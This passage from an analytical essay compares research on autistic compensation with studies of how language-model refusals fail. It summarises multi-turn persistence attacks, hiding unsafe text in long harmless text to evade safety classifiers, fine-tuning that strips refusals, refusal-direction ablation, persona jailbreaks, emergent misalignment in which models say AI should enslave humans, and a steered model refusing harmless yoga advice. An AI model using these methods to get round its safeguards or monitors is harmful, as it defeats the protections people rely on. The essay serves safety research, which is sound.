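Poor understanding can also make a model look safer than it is. Nawal and colleagues examined harmless-looking answers from four small models that had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In 51.5%, the model cited language difficulties or gave an answer that did not address the request. In a test that counts only harmful answers, all of these responses would look like the result of safety training.

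### Which changes do the most damage?

Almost any theory predicts some failures on unfamiliar inputs, so the clinical account would be more useful if it predicted which changes weaken refusals most. Livingston and Happé name ambiguity as well as novelty as a source of difficulty, so a request with an unclear purpose should weaken refusals more than an equally unfamiliar one with a clear purpose. The past-tense results fit this, since a historical question leaves the user's purpose unclear. But a translated request is as clear as the original, and translation also severely weakened refusals in some models.

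Gaps in training explain more of the pattern. Refusals weakened steadily as languages became rarer, and adding a few safety examples in the missing style or tense largely restored them. The results on style also show that the relevant gap is in examples of refusing harmful requests, which can be missing even when the form is very familiar from harmless ones.

Mismatched generalization predicts, more specifically, that harmful answers should be most common when a model understands a form of request well but has had little safety training in it. If the form is so unfamiliar that the model can't understand the request, harmful answers should become rarer again.

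Nawal and colleagues' results roughly fit this. Once the four commercial models had fetched a page, they answered harmfully 46.5% of the time in English, 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi, and 60.7% in the four rarer languages. In the small models, which understood less, the rate fell across the same language groups, from 64.3% to 58.4% to 52.7%. The comparison is imperfect because the models did not fetch pages for exactly the same requests in each language. Still, the clinical account attributes the failure to poor understanding, so it gives no reason to expect that understanding less would make failure less likely.

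A fairer test of the clinical account would separately vary how often a form appears in safety training and how clear the request's purpose is. If an unclear purpose weakened refusals even in forms that safety training had covered thoroughly, ambiguity would have an effect of its own. The test would need requests for which a full answer is equally harmful whatever the user's purpose, because otherwise answering the unclear ones might be reasonable.

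## Long conversations and social effort under strain

The load prediction is that refusals, like compensation, weaken when resources run short. It rests on Livingston and Happé's view that compensation uses general mental resources. *What We Know and Do Not Know About Camouflaging, Impression Management* similarly states that impression management, the effort to come across well, uses up cognitive resources in people generally.

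On this view, compensating is tiring, and it fails when a person is tired or overloaded. The load prediction depends on the second claim, but most of the clinical research concerns the first.

### Exhaustion, burnout and stress

Hodge and Meltzoff (2026) reviewed 48 studies in *The relationship between autistic camouflaging and mental health*. In interviews and open-ended surveys, people linked camouflaging to exhaustion more often than to any other problem, and they blamed the exhaustion on constantly watching themselves and others. Some described autistic burnout, which involves long-term exhaustion, a loss of skills and less tolerance of sensory stimulation.

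A few of these accounts directly support the second claim. One person said they could manage among non-autistic people while mentally well, but "if I'm stressed … it all turns to jelly". In another study, people said burnout left them with less energy or ability to camouflage. But someone who camouflages less when exhausted may have decided to stop, rather than tried and failed.

Questionnaires give broader but less direct evidence. Autistic people who camouflaged more tended to report more stress in eight of nine studies, and more burnout in all four studies that examined it. The high compensators studied by Livingston and colleagues also tended to report more anxiety. The link with burnout may come partly from how burnout is defined. When one group of researchers set out to define autistic burnout, 82% of participants in the early stages wanted the definition to include fatigue from camouflaging.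 *It is More Anxiousness than Role-playing* fitted a statistical model in which camouflaging leads to burnout, but the direction of the effect is an assumption of such a model, and the fit was barely acceptable.

The evidence on compensation is weaker still. In studies that measured the parts of camouflaging separately, mental health problems usually correlated most strongly with assimilation. Many assimilation questions ask about feelings, such as whether people feel free to be themselves, so they may partly measure distress. Non-autistic people who camouflage report similar problems.

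If effort uses up a resource, strain should soon follow. One study in the review measured stress four hours after people reported masking. Those who masked more on average were more stressed, but masking more at a particular moment did not predict a person's stress later that day. In another study, which followed people over time, camouflaging at the start did not predict changes in anxiety or depression.

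Conde-Pumpido Zubizarreta, Isaksson and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of camouflaging autistic traits on psychological and physiological stress*, tested 315 twins in Sweden, 69 of them autistic. They measured cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress, in the twins' hair. Hair takes up cortisol as it grows, so each sample reflected cortisol levels over about five months. They measured camouflaging as the gap between a person's autistic traits on a questionnaire and their ADOS score.

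Across the whole sample, people who camouflaged more had slightly higher cortisol. The study estimated that cortisol was about 11% higher for each standard deviation increase in camouflaging. The link disappeared when the researchers compared each twin with their co-twin. Twins share a family background and many or all of their genes, so these shared factors may explain both the camouflaging and the cortisol.

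In the 12 pairs where both twins were autistic, the twin who camouflaged more had lower cortisol, but only after the researchers adjusted for asthma and allergies. Conde-Pumpido Zubizarreta and colleagues suggest that successful camouflaging may protect people from bullying, or that long-term stress may suppress the body's cortisol response. But if both high and low cortisol can be signs of strain, we can't use cortisol to determine whether camouflaging is a strain. The researchers also did not examine whether stress makes camouflaging less effective.

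### Experiments that make social tasks harder

Experiments can test the second claim by increasing the demands on people. Wu, Biondo and colleagues (2020), in *Mentalising and conversation-following in autism*, began with a clinician's observation that autistic people often find group conversations hard to follow. Following a group requires switching attention between more speakers and understanding more minds.

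To separate these, the researchers showed 12 clips from BBC television to 30 autistic and 43 non-autistic adults with similar IQs. Half the clips had two speakers and half had three to five. Half of the 12 clips also required viewers to work out what someone thought or intended, as when a mother makes a feeble excuse for missing her daughter's fashion show. In the others, people mostly exchanged facts. Participants had 27 seconds to answer each multiple-choice question, and the table gives the share they answered correctly.

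| Type of clip | Non-autistic adults | Autistic adults |
|---|---|---|
| Two speakers, high demand on theory of mind | 76% | 67% |
| Several speakers, high demand on theory of mind | 74% | 58% |
| Two speakers, low demand on theory of mind | 86% | 78% |
| Several speakers, low demand on theory of mind | 59% | 58% |

Extra speakers added about 1.7 errors in each group. The autistic adults did clearly worse than the non-autistic adults only when the clips made high demands on theory of mind. They also took longer to answer questions about those clips.

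This counts somewhat against a simple version of the load account. If autistic adults followed conversations by using general attention instead of an automatic ability, their understanding should have dropped more than that of the non-autistic adults when there were more speakers. However, the result depends heavily on the last row, where the non-autistic adults also did badly. With two speakers, the gap between the groups was about the same whether the demand on theory of mind was high or low. Participants also watched the conversations without taking part, so Wu and colleagues measured how well they understood other people, not how well they compensated.

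A more direct method, as Livingston and Happé suggested, is to give people a second task that competes for the same mental resources.

Burnel, Perrone-Bertolotti and colleagues (2017) came closest to this test in *Role of Two Types of Syntactic Embedding in Belief Attribution in Adults*. They showed wordless cartoons to 22 adults with Asperger syndrome and 50 non-autistic adults and asked them to choose the right ending. Some endings depended on what a character believed and others on physical causes. Participants watched in silence or while repeating sentences or strings of syllables. If the autistic adults were working out beliefs in words, talking should have disrupted them more than the non-autistic adults.

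Repeating syllables had no significant effect on the autistic adults' accuracy for either kind of ending, but it made the non-autistic adults worse at judging beliefs in particular. Burnel and colleagues suggest that autistic adults may not use inner speech for this task, or may use it so often that they have become expert at using it while talking. The second explanation would make almost any result compatible with compensation.

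The researchers found one indirect sign of verbal strategies. During the cartoons, the autistic adults made more mistakes repeating sentences that report a claim than similar sentences that do not. Reasoning about a belief may use the same grammar as reporting a claim. But this analysis combined the cartoons about beliefs with those about physical causes, so the mistakes may be unrelated to theory of mind. Each person's belief score in each condition also came from only six cartoons. The study therefore does not support the load prediction, but it is too coarse to refute it.

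Results from tasks that do not involve theory of mind are also mixed. Burnel and colleagues cite studies in which a second task disrupted autistic people more than, as much as or less than non-autistic people. In *Does Ongoing Task Load Influence Prospective Remembering in Autism Spectrum Disorders?*, Nürnberg and Altgassen (2026) tested 50 autistic and 51 non-autistic adults. Participants watched a stream of letters and judged whether each matched the letter two or three places earlier. They also had to remember to press a different key for vowels, which tested prospective memory, the ability to carry out an intention later.

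The autistic adults remembered the vowels about as often as the non-autistic adults, but they rated the task as more effortful. That fits the idea that autistic people work harder to perform equally well, although they may just have judged their own effort differently. The harder letter task did not reduce memory for the vowels in either group, so the experiment could not show whether extra load harms autistic people more.

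An experiment on compensation would need to show that mental load worsens social behaviour more in people who compensate than in others who behave equally well without the load. Worse behaviour under load would not be enough by itself, because in *Multitasking during social interactions in adolescence and early adulthood* (2015), both adolescents and adults did worse on a social task when they had to keep more unrelated information in mind.

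No published experiment appears to have shown compensation itself failing under load. A suitable experiment would recruit people with good social behaviour and a measured difficulty with theory of mind, like the high compensators in the 2018 study. Participants would hold a conversation with and without a second task, while observers who did not know about the second task rated their behaviour. Until then, the best evidence that compensation breaks down under strain is autistic people's accounts of their own lives. These accounts are consistent, but they do not measure the size of the effect.

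### Refusals in conversations of 101 turns

Conversations with language models can be much longer than most safety tests. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (September 2026), Salmani and Lewis tested whether three downloadable models kept refusing when a user persisted. The models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. A second copy of each model played the user and pursued one of two harmful goals, one about specialised medical advice and the other about weapons.

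Salmani and Lewis count each message from either side as a turn, so turn 11 is the model's sixth reply and turn 101 is its 51st. For the short conversations, they generated two versions of every message and followed every branch, which produced 2,048 conversations. They did this ten times for each model and goal. Following every branch to turn 101 would be impossible, so they sampled 2,500 longer conversations for each model and goal. The table gives the share of replies that an automatic classifier judged safe.

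| Model and goal | First reply | Turn 11 | Turn 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In one set of branching conversations with Llama, for example, nearly all replies were safe at first, but only about 45% were by turn 11. These figures count only the replies at a given turn, so the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply by then is at least as high as the share of unsafe replies at that turn.

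The researchers kept the opening request, the models and the classifier fixed. They also scored the simulated user's messages to check whether the user became more aggressive over time. The user's messages were safe more often later in the conversation, while the model's replies kept getting worse. An increase in openly harmful messages therefore can't explain the decline, although a message that looks innocent can still serve a harmful goal.

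The study supports one part of the load prediction, that refusals weaken in long conversations. But it did not measure whether the models' other skills held up, had no equally long, harmless conversation for comparison, and used only two harmful goals. Salmani and Lewis say they can't separate the effects of length, repetition and the model's own earlier replies.

Persistence might also wear down a person who is not compensating for anything, since many people eventually agree to a favour they have refused several times. A model that gives in to a persistent user therefore does not necessarily have the hidden difficulty that the clinical account describes.

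### When harmless text hides harmful text

Research on safety classifiers controls better for length. These classifiers are separate models that check users' messages and a chatbot's answers, and developers often use them as a second line of defence. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 classifier configurations on texts of about 250 to 32,000 words.

In one condition, a short unsafe passage sat inside harmless text from Wikipedia. As the harmless text grew, the average share of unsafe passages that the classifiers detected fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. In the other condition, copies of the unsafe passage filled the whole text, and detection fell only from 85.4% to 67.5% over the same lengths. Most of the decline in the first condition therefore came from dilution, as the unsafe passage made up a smaller share of the text.

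The comparison probably understates the effect of length, because repeating a passage gives a classifier more chances to detect it. Further tests on six classifiers support dilution. A model divides its attention among all the text in its input, and as the harmless text grew, the share that went to the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. Shortening the text helped only when the unsafe passage remained. Detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2% when Chen and colleagues left only that passage visible, but fell to 24.0% when they kept an equal amount of random harmless text instead.

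These results concern classifiers that judge texts, not chat models' refusals. They also make the long-conversation study harder to interpret, because it used one of the same classifiers, Llama Guard 4, to judge replies. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 4 detected 55.5% of unsafe passages in the shortest texts and 7.3% in the longest. If it missed more unsafe replies as conversations grew, safety declined more steeply than the table suggests. But many harmful requests earlier in a conversation might also cause it to label a harmless reply unsafe. Human ratings of each reply on its own would help settle this.

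### Depletion, dilution or continuation

Three explanations could account for refusals that weaken in long conversations. The model may run short of some resource, as a tired person does. The signs of harm may become diluted. Or the model may continue a pattern from earlier in the conversation.

Depletion fits language models worst, because a model has the same parameters at turn 101 as at turn 1. Its nearest equivalent to a limited resource is attention, which it must spread over more text as the conversation grows. This makes depletion hard to distinguish from dilution, except that depletion should depend on effort, while dilution should depend only on the share of relevant text.

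The timing of the decline is also evidence against depletion. Averaged over the six combinations in the table, the share of safe replies fell from 96% at the first reply to 49% at the sixth and 31% at the 51st, so most of the decline happened while the conversations were still short. If the models were gradually running out of something, we would expect refusals to hold at first and fail later.

Dilution explains the classifiers' results well but the chat models' results less well. In Salmani and Lewis's conversations, the user kept pursuing the same harmful goal, so they resembled Chen and colleagues' repeated passages more than a single passage hidden in harmless text. Dilution may still have mattered later, when the user's messages became less openly harmful.

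Continuation fits the early decline better. Work on autoregressive consistency showed that models tend to continue an answer in the direction it has already taken, and the same may be true of a whole conversation. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute many failures in long conversations to models conditioning on their own earlier answers. They also observed that an explicit refusal can make later refusals more likely, whereas under depletion each refusal should make the next one less likely.

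If refusals reinforce refusals, though, it may seem odd that models which nearly always refused at first later gave in. A simple calculation shows how this can happen without any gradual weakening. Let $p_n$ be the probability that reply $n$ is safe. After a safe reply, the next one is unsafe with probability $a$. After an unsafe reply, the next one is safe with probability $b$. Then

$$p_{n+1} = (1-a)\,p_n + b\,(1-p_n)$$

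Suppose that $p_1 = 0.96$, $a = 0.16$ and $b = 0.07$. The model then usually repeats its previous choice, whether it refused or complied. The share of safe replies is 48% at the sixth reply and 30% at the 51st, close to the averages that Salmani and Lewis found, even though $a$ and $b$ stay constant. The share falls because the model is more likely to lapse after refusing ($a$) than to recover after complying ($b$).

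I chose these numbers to fit the averages, so the match does not show that the models work this way. The calculation also does not explain the first lapse, which has to happen before a model can continue the pattern. Chance or a reworded request might cause it. With these numbers, the decline would be almost over by the 20th reply, but Salmani and Lewis report a case in which safety fell further near the end, so something else may contribute in very long conversations.

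Models may fail in long conversations partly because they weren't trained on them. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle both images and text on conversations of up to ten turns, in which a simulated attacker adapted to the model's answers. The larger model's average safety score in conversations rose from 24.7 to 64.9 out of 100, and the remaining failures tended to come later. Its score on single requests also rose, from 56.2 to 87.9, so only part of the improvement may be specific to conversations. Still, long conversations are a problem partly because they are unfamiliar, and training can reduce that problem.

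Continuation is the best explanation for the chat models at present, and dilution is the best explanation for the classifiers. Neither process closely resembles what happens when a person's effort runs out. Refusals do weaken in long conversations, which matches the load prediction, but there is no good evidence yet that load is the cause.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could distinguish between the three explanations by comparing conversations of equal length that end with the same harmful request and differ only in what comes before it. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

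| What the researcher compares | Depletion | Dilution | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demanding harmless conversation with an easy one | Fewer refusals after the demanding one | No difference | No difference |
| Harmless text before the request with repeated copies of the request | No difference | Fewer refusals after harmless text | No difference |
| Earlier replies that comply with earlier replies that refuse | No difference, or fewer refusals after refusing | No difference | Fewer refusals after complying |

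The second comparison should present all the text in a single message, so that the model has no earlier replies to continue. The third should use identical user messages, so that only the model's replies differ.

Each conversation also needs a version that ends in a harmless request, to rule out general caution. The researchers should give the model an ordinary problem, such as arithmetic, at the same point. The load prediction would gain its first clear support if a demanding conversation weakened refusals but the model still solved the problem as well as before. If this effect disappeared in a model trained on many long, demanding conversations, novelty would be the better explanation.

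## Refusals lost through brief further training

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, unlike prefilling, rewording and long conversations. Afterwards, the model may comply with plainly worded harmful requests that it used to refuse almost every time.

### A hundred harmful examples

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Each gradient step adjusted the model's parameters slightly to make a batch of these answers more probable. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

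The damage is so fast partly because of what the training minimises. For each example, this is the loss

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is large when the model finds the example answer improbable. A safety-trained model gives the first token of a harmful answer a very low probability. If that probability is 0.01, the token adds about 4.6 to the loss, whereas a later token with a probability of 0.9 adds only about 0.1. As in safety training, the least probable tokens get the strongest upward push, so fine-tuning changes the opening most.

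Qi and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. The loss, the size of the adjustments, and the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models were all greatest over the first few tokens. These measurements show where the model changed most, but not whether those changes caused the harmful answers. To test that, the researchers had to prevent the changes.

### Protecting the first five tokens

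They did this by weakening the push on a token once its probability had moved too far. In effect, they multiplied the push at position $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start of training the two models are identical, so $w_t$ is 1 and the push has its usual size. As the example token becomes more probable than it was before, $w_t$ falls towards 0, and it falls faster when $\beta_t$ is large. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as probable, the push falls to about 2% of its usual size if $\beta_t$ is 2, but only to about 89% if it is 0.1.

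The researchers combined this constraint with a warm-up, in which the first ten steps are smaller than usual. The table shows Llama 2's attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples and on three harmless tasks.

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Summarising dialogues | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
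| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Solving maths problems | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

With harmful examples, the warm-up alone did nothing, and the constraint alone left a rate of 29.1%. The constraint has no effect until the model has begun to change, so large early steps can do damage first.

Qi and colleagues also applied the weak setting of 0.1 to every token, and the attack success rate was 86.2%. This run provides the best evidence about cause, because it differed from the one that reached 4.6% only in how tightly it constrained the first five tokens. Large changes to those tokens must therefore account for most of the harmful answers. A strong constraint on every token lowered the rate to 0.5%, but it also stopped the model from learning. After training on maths problems under that constraint, the model solved 2.1% of them, compared with 37.4% when the strong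 constraint covered only the first five tokens.

However, the test counted only answers that the model began itself. A model could keep its refusal openings and still become more willing to continue a harmful answer that someone else had started. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) also cites an attack that gets past defences that act only on the first tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) instead constrains safety-relevant tokens wherever they occur. Its method limited attack success to 6–9% on one test of newer small models, but only to 14–30% on another.

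### Harmless examples

Fine-tuning Llama 2 to summarise dialogues, one of the three harmless tasks in the table, raised its attack success rate to 23.4%. Gemma's rate barely changed, from 1.8% before fine-tuning to between 2.0% and 2.9% after each harmless task. But Qi and colleagues trained Gemma at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, so the comparison does not show that Gemma's refusals were more robust. Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Gemma's rate to 81.6% even at the lower learning rate.

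Qi and colleagues suggest that training on harmless data weakens refusals by accident. Safety-trained models learn to begin helpful answers with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples in a summarising task begin with the summary itself. The model gives such openings a low probability, so the first training steps change its openings sharply and may disturb its refusal openings too. The timing in one run on dialogues supports this, as the attack success rate reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600.

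The table also supports this, since starting with smaller training steps prevented nearly all the damage from harmless tasks but none of the damage from harmful examples. Harmful examples push the model towards compliance throughout training, while harmless tasks seem to do damage mainly through a few oversized steps at the start.

Newer models have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary instructions and answers, and its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand lowered Llama's rate to 0%, but the same kind of harmless training then raised it to 85.7%. LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, weakened refusals more slowly. With it, Llama's rate was 2.4% after 100 examples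 and 44.8% after 5,000.

Guo and colleagues argue that refusals are far more fragile than a model's other abilities. Their results for Qwen support this, since its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. But Llama's score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so Llama lost nearly a third of its margin over chance, which means the further training weakened more than its refusals.

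The type of data matters too, according to the largest study of harmless fine-tuning, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of those versions. General instructions of the kind Guo and colleagues used weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly did not, although maths raised compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. Size gave limited protection. Among the LoRA versions with weakened refusals, those of the largest Qwen3 model complied with 13% to 22% of harmful requests, compared with 23% to 34% for the smallest.

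*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations besides early tokens: safety may depend on a small share of the parameters, models may tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning data may do more damage when it resembles the data used for safety training. Guo and colleagues also tested whether a few unusual examples caused the damage, by choosing the 100 that conflicted least with safety. The attack success rate was lower than with random examples, but still 52.7%.

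### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice in reply to innocent questions. This behavior, which they called emergent misalignment, appeared in about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and in none of the original model's. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The eight questions probably overstate how common the behavior is, since *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of 6% for a broader set of 48.

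Losing refusals is a different failure from emergent misalignment. The models trained on flawed code usually still refused openly harmful requests, whereas models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Broad misalignment also did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intention implied by the examples matters as well as the code itself. They also found emergent misalignment in a base model, so it cannot simply be the loss of safety training.

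Researchers have since found the effect in other large models, but not all. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping training early usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, but they based this on one much smaller model.

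Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think narrow training strengthens a harmful persona that the model learned in pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a pattern of internal activity that seems to represent such a persona. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, and adding it to a model without any fine-tuning produced them in up to 45.4% of cases.

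In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the training generalises in an ordinary way, to questions that resemble the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and data, fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to questions further from the training data, as measured in the original model's internal activity (average correlation −0.73). Rewriting the same training content in a different format roughly halved misalignment.

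The blocking experiment is the stronger evidence about what causes the change, because it intervened on the suspected cause. But Li and colleagues found that removing a pattern taken from one misaligned model could make another one worse, so a single persona is unlikely to explain every case. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open, because the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and training data.

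### A lesson that removes a rule

Livingston and Happé expect compensation to fail when demands exceed a person's resources or when a supportive environment changes. Some autistic people manage well for years because a partner helps them make sense of social situations, and they may seek a diagnosis only when they lose that support. *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism*, a self-report study, likewise calls shallow strategies a finite resource. But someone who is exhausted or has lost a supportive partner still knows the strategies, so rest or new support should bring the behaviour back without relearning.

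A fine-tuned model fails even when the request is short, plain and of a kind it used to refuse, so the novelty and load predictions give no reason to expect the failure. The failure comes from a change in the model rather than in the demands on it, and that change lasts until someone trains the model again.

The clinical account has no counterpart to this loss. It describes shallow strategies as fragile in use, but not as easy to unlearn. Someone who has practised deliberate eye contact for thirty years may still find it impossible on a bad day. The nearest everyday case might be a person who takes a job answering emergency calls, learns to skip greetings, and for a while forgets them at home. But that is one habit interfering with another, which can happen to anyone, and a reminder would correct it.

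The comparison holds up better on whether knowledge survives the failure. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using each original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. It still separated harmful from harmless requests in all 138 fine-tuned models when applied to activity at the end of the request. Just before the answer began, the activity for harmful requests had moved closer to that for harmless ones, especially in models whose refusals had weakened more. The classifier did somewhat less well on requests from unfamiliar sources, and it can't show whether the model uses the information it detects.

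Guo and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's knowledge of harm in place. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, much as animals quickly relearn a response after extinction. In one model, starting the answer with a refusal phrase cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without retraining. Refusal openings worked nearly as well on base models, though, which weakens this second piece of evidence. The quick recovery should also be tested on a model without safety training. If ten examples taught that model to refuse just as well, the recovery would show only that refusing is easy to learn.

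Even if the knowledge survives, the mismatch is the reverse of compensation, because behaviour gets worse while the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones seems to persist. Emergent misalignment resembles the clinical account even less, since that account concerns how people cope with a difficulty and includes nothing like a sudden turn towards malice.

The explanation based on early tokens predicts much more than the clinical account does. It led Qi and colleagues to expect that protecting the first five tokens would preserve most refusals during harmful fine-tuning, and their experiment could easily have proved them wrong. A comparable prediction from the clinical account would specify which kinds of new learning should erase a social strategy, but nobody appears to have studied that in people who compensate.

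## Models that recognise harm and still comply

Fine-tuned models that had stopped refusing harmful requests still showed different internal activity for those requests than for harmless ones. This matters for the probe prediction because, if a model behaves well despite being unable to recognise harm, that inability should show in its internal activity as it reads a request.

### How a direction can stand for a concept

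A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, often several thousand long. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A concept can correspond to a direction in that space, with points further along it representing the concept more strongly.

The usual way to find a direction is to compare averages. If $h(x)$ is the activity for request $x$, $H$ a set of harmful requests and $S$ a set of harmless ones, the direction is

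$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h(x)$$

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (6, 3) for harmful requests and (2, 3) for harmless ones. The direction would be (4, 0), because the two averages would differ only in the first number.

Finding a direction shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. Researchers test for a causal effect by changing the activity and seeing whether the answer changes. If a direction causes refusals, adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should stop the model refusing harmful ones.

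Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found a direction in each model's activations that affects refusal. Removing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

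Later work complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but did not eliminate them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear requests, but shifting a model's activations along any of the directions had similar effects on its behaviour.

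### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Researchers find a refusal direction by comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers, so the direction could represent either the harm or the refusal.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the model's activity clustered by whether the request was harmful. A few formatting tokens later, just before the answer, it clustered by whether the model would refuse. Zhao and colleagues reported that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite.

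Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so that test could not show what each direction represented. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

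The last result suggests that the refusal direction mainly makes negative words more likely, even when those words imply that a harmful request is harmless. Commenting on an online post about the work, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to help. The researchers accepted that the direction may work shallowly, by producing refusal words directly. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that refusals depend heavily on their opening words.

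Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weakened the model's internal refusal signal but left much of its harmfulness signal in place. A detector they built from the harmfulness signal caught 75% of the persuasion-based jailbreaks they tested on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

### When recognition does not lead to refusal

In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise harm without refusing. They gave three small models 100 ambiguous prompts, each with an innocent and a harmful reading, and added a direction for recognising harm. With the direction added, Mistral read 74% of the prompts as harmful, up from 27%, and Qwen read 96% as harmful, up from 8%. Both refused more than 93% of the prompts they read as harmful. Llama read 42% as harmful but refused only 9.5% of those. For the rest,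 it wrote something dark and added a warning.

Wu and colleagues take Llama's behaviour as evidence that recognition and refusal are separate. But half of the prompts asked for a story or description, and a grim story is not necessarily a harmful answer, so there may have been little reason for Llama to refuse. In another test, the researchers disabled the components that carry refusal and strengthened the recognition signal up to twentyfold. The models never refused, but that was likely with those components disabled. The results for Mistral and Qwen suggest that recognition normally leads to refusal.

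Jailbreaks can interfere with either a model's recognition of harm or its refusal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured signals of harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B during three kinds of successful jailbreak. When the attack asked the model to adopt a persona, the harmfulness signal stayed strong and the refusal signal weakened. When the attack reworded the request, the harmfulness signal disappeared although the refusal signal was active. When it disguised the request as code, both signals were weak. Only the persona attack clearly fits the description of a model that recognises harm and still complies.

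The harmfulness signal returned once the model began writing its answer, strongly in the first two cases and weakly in the third. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it produces it. However, they found this later signal by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may partly reflect the subject of the text already written. For example, a model continuing a passage about weapons will have activity related to weapons whether or not it recognises the passage as harmful.

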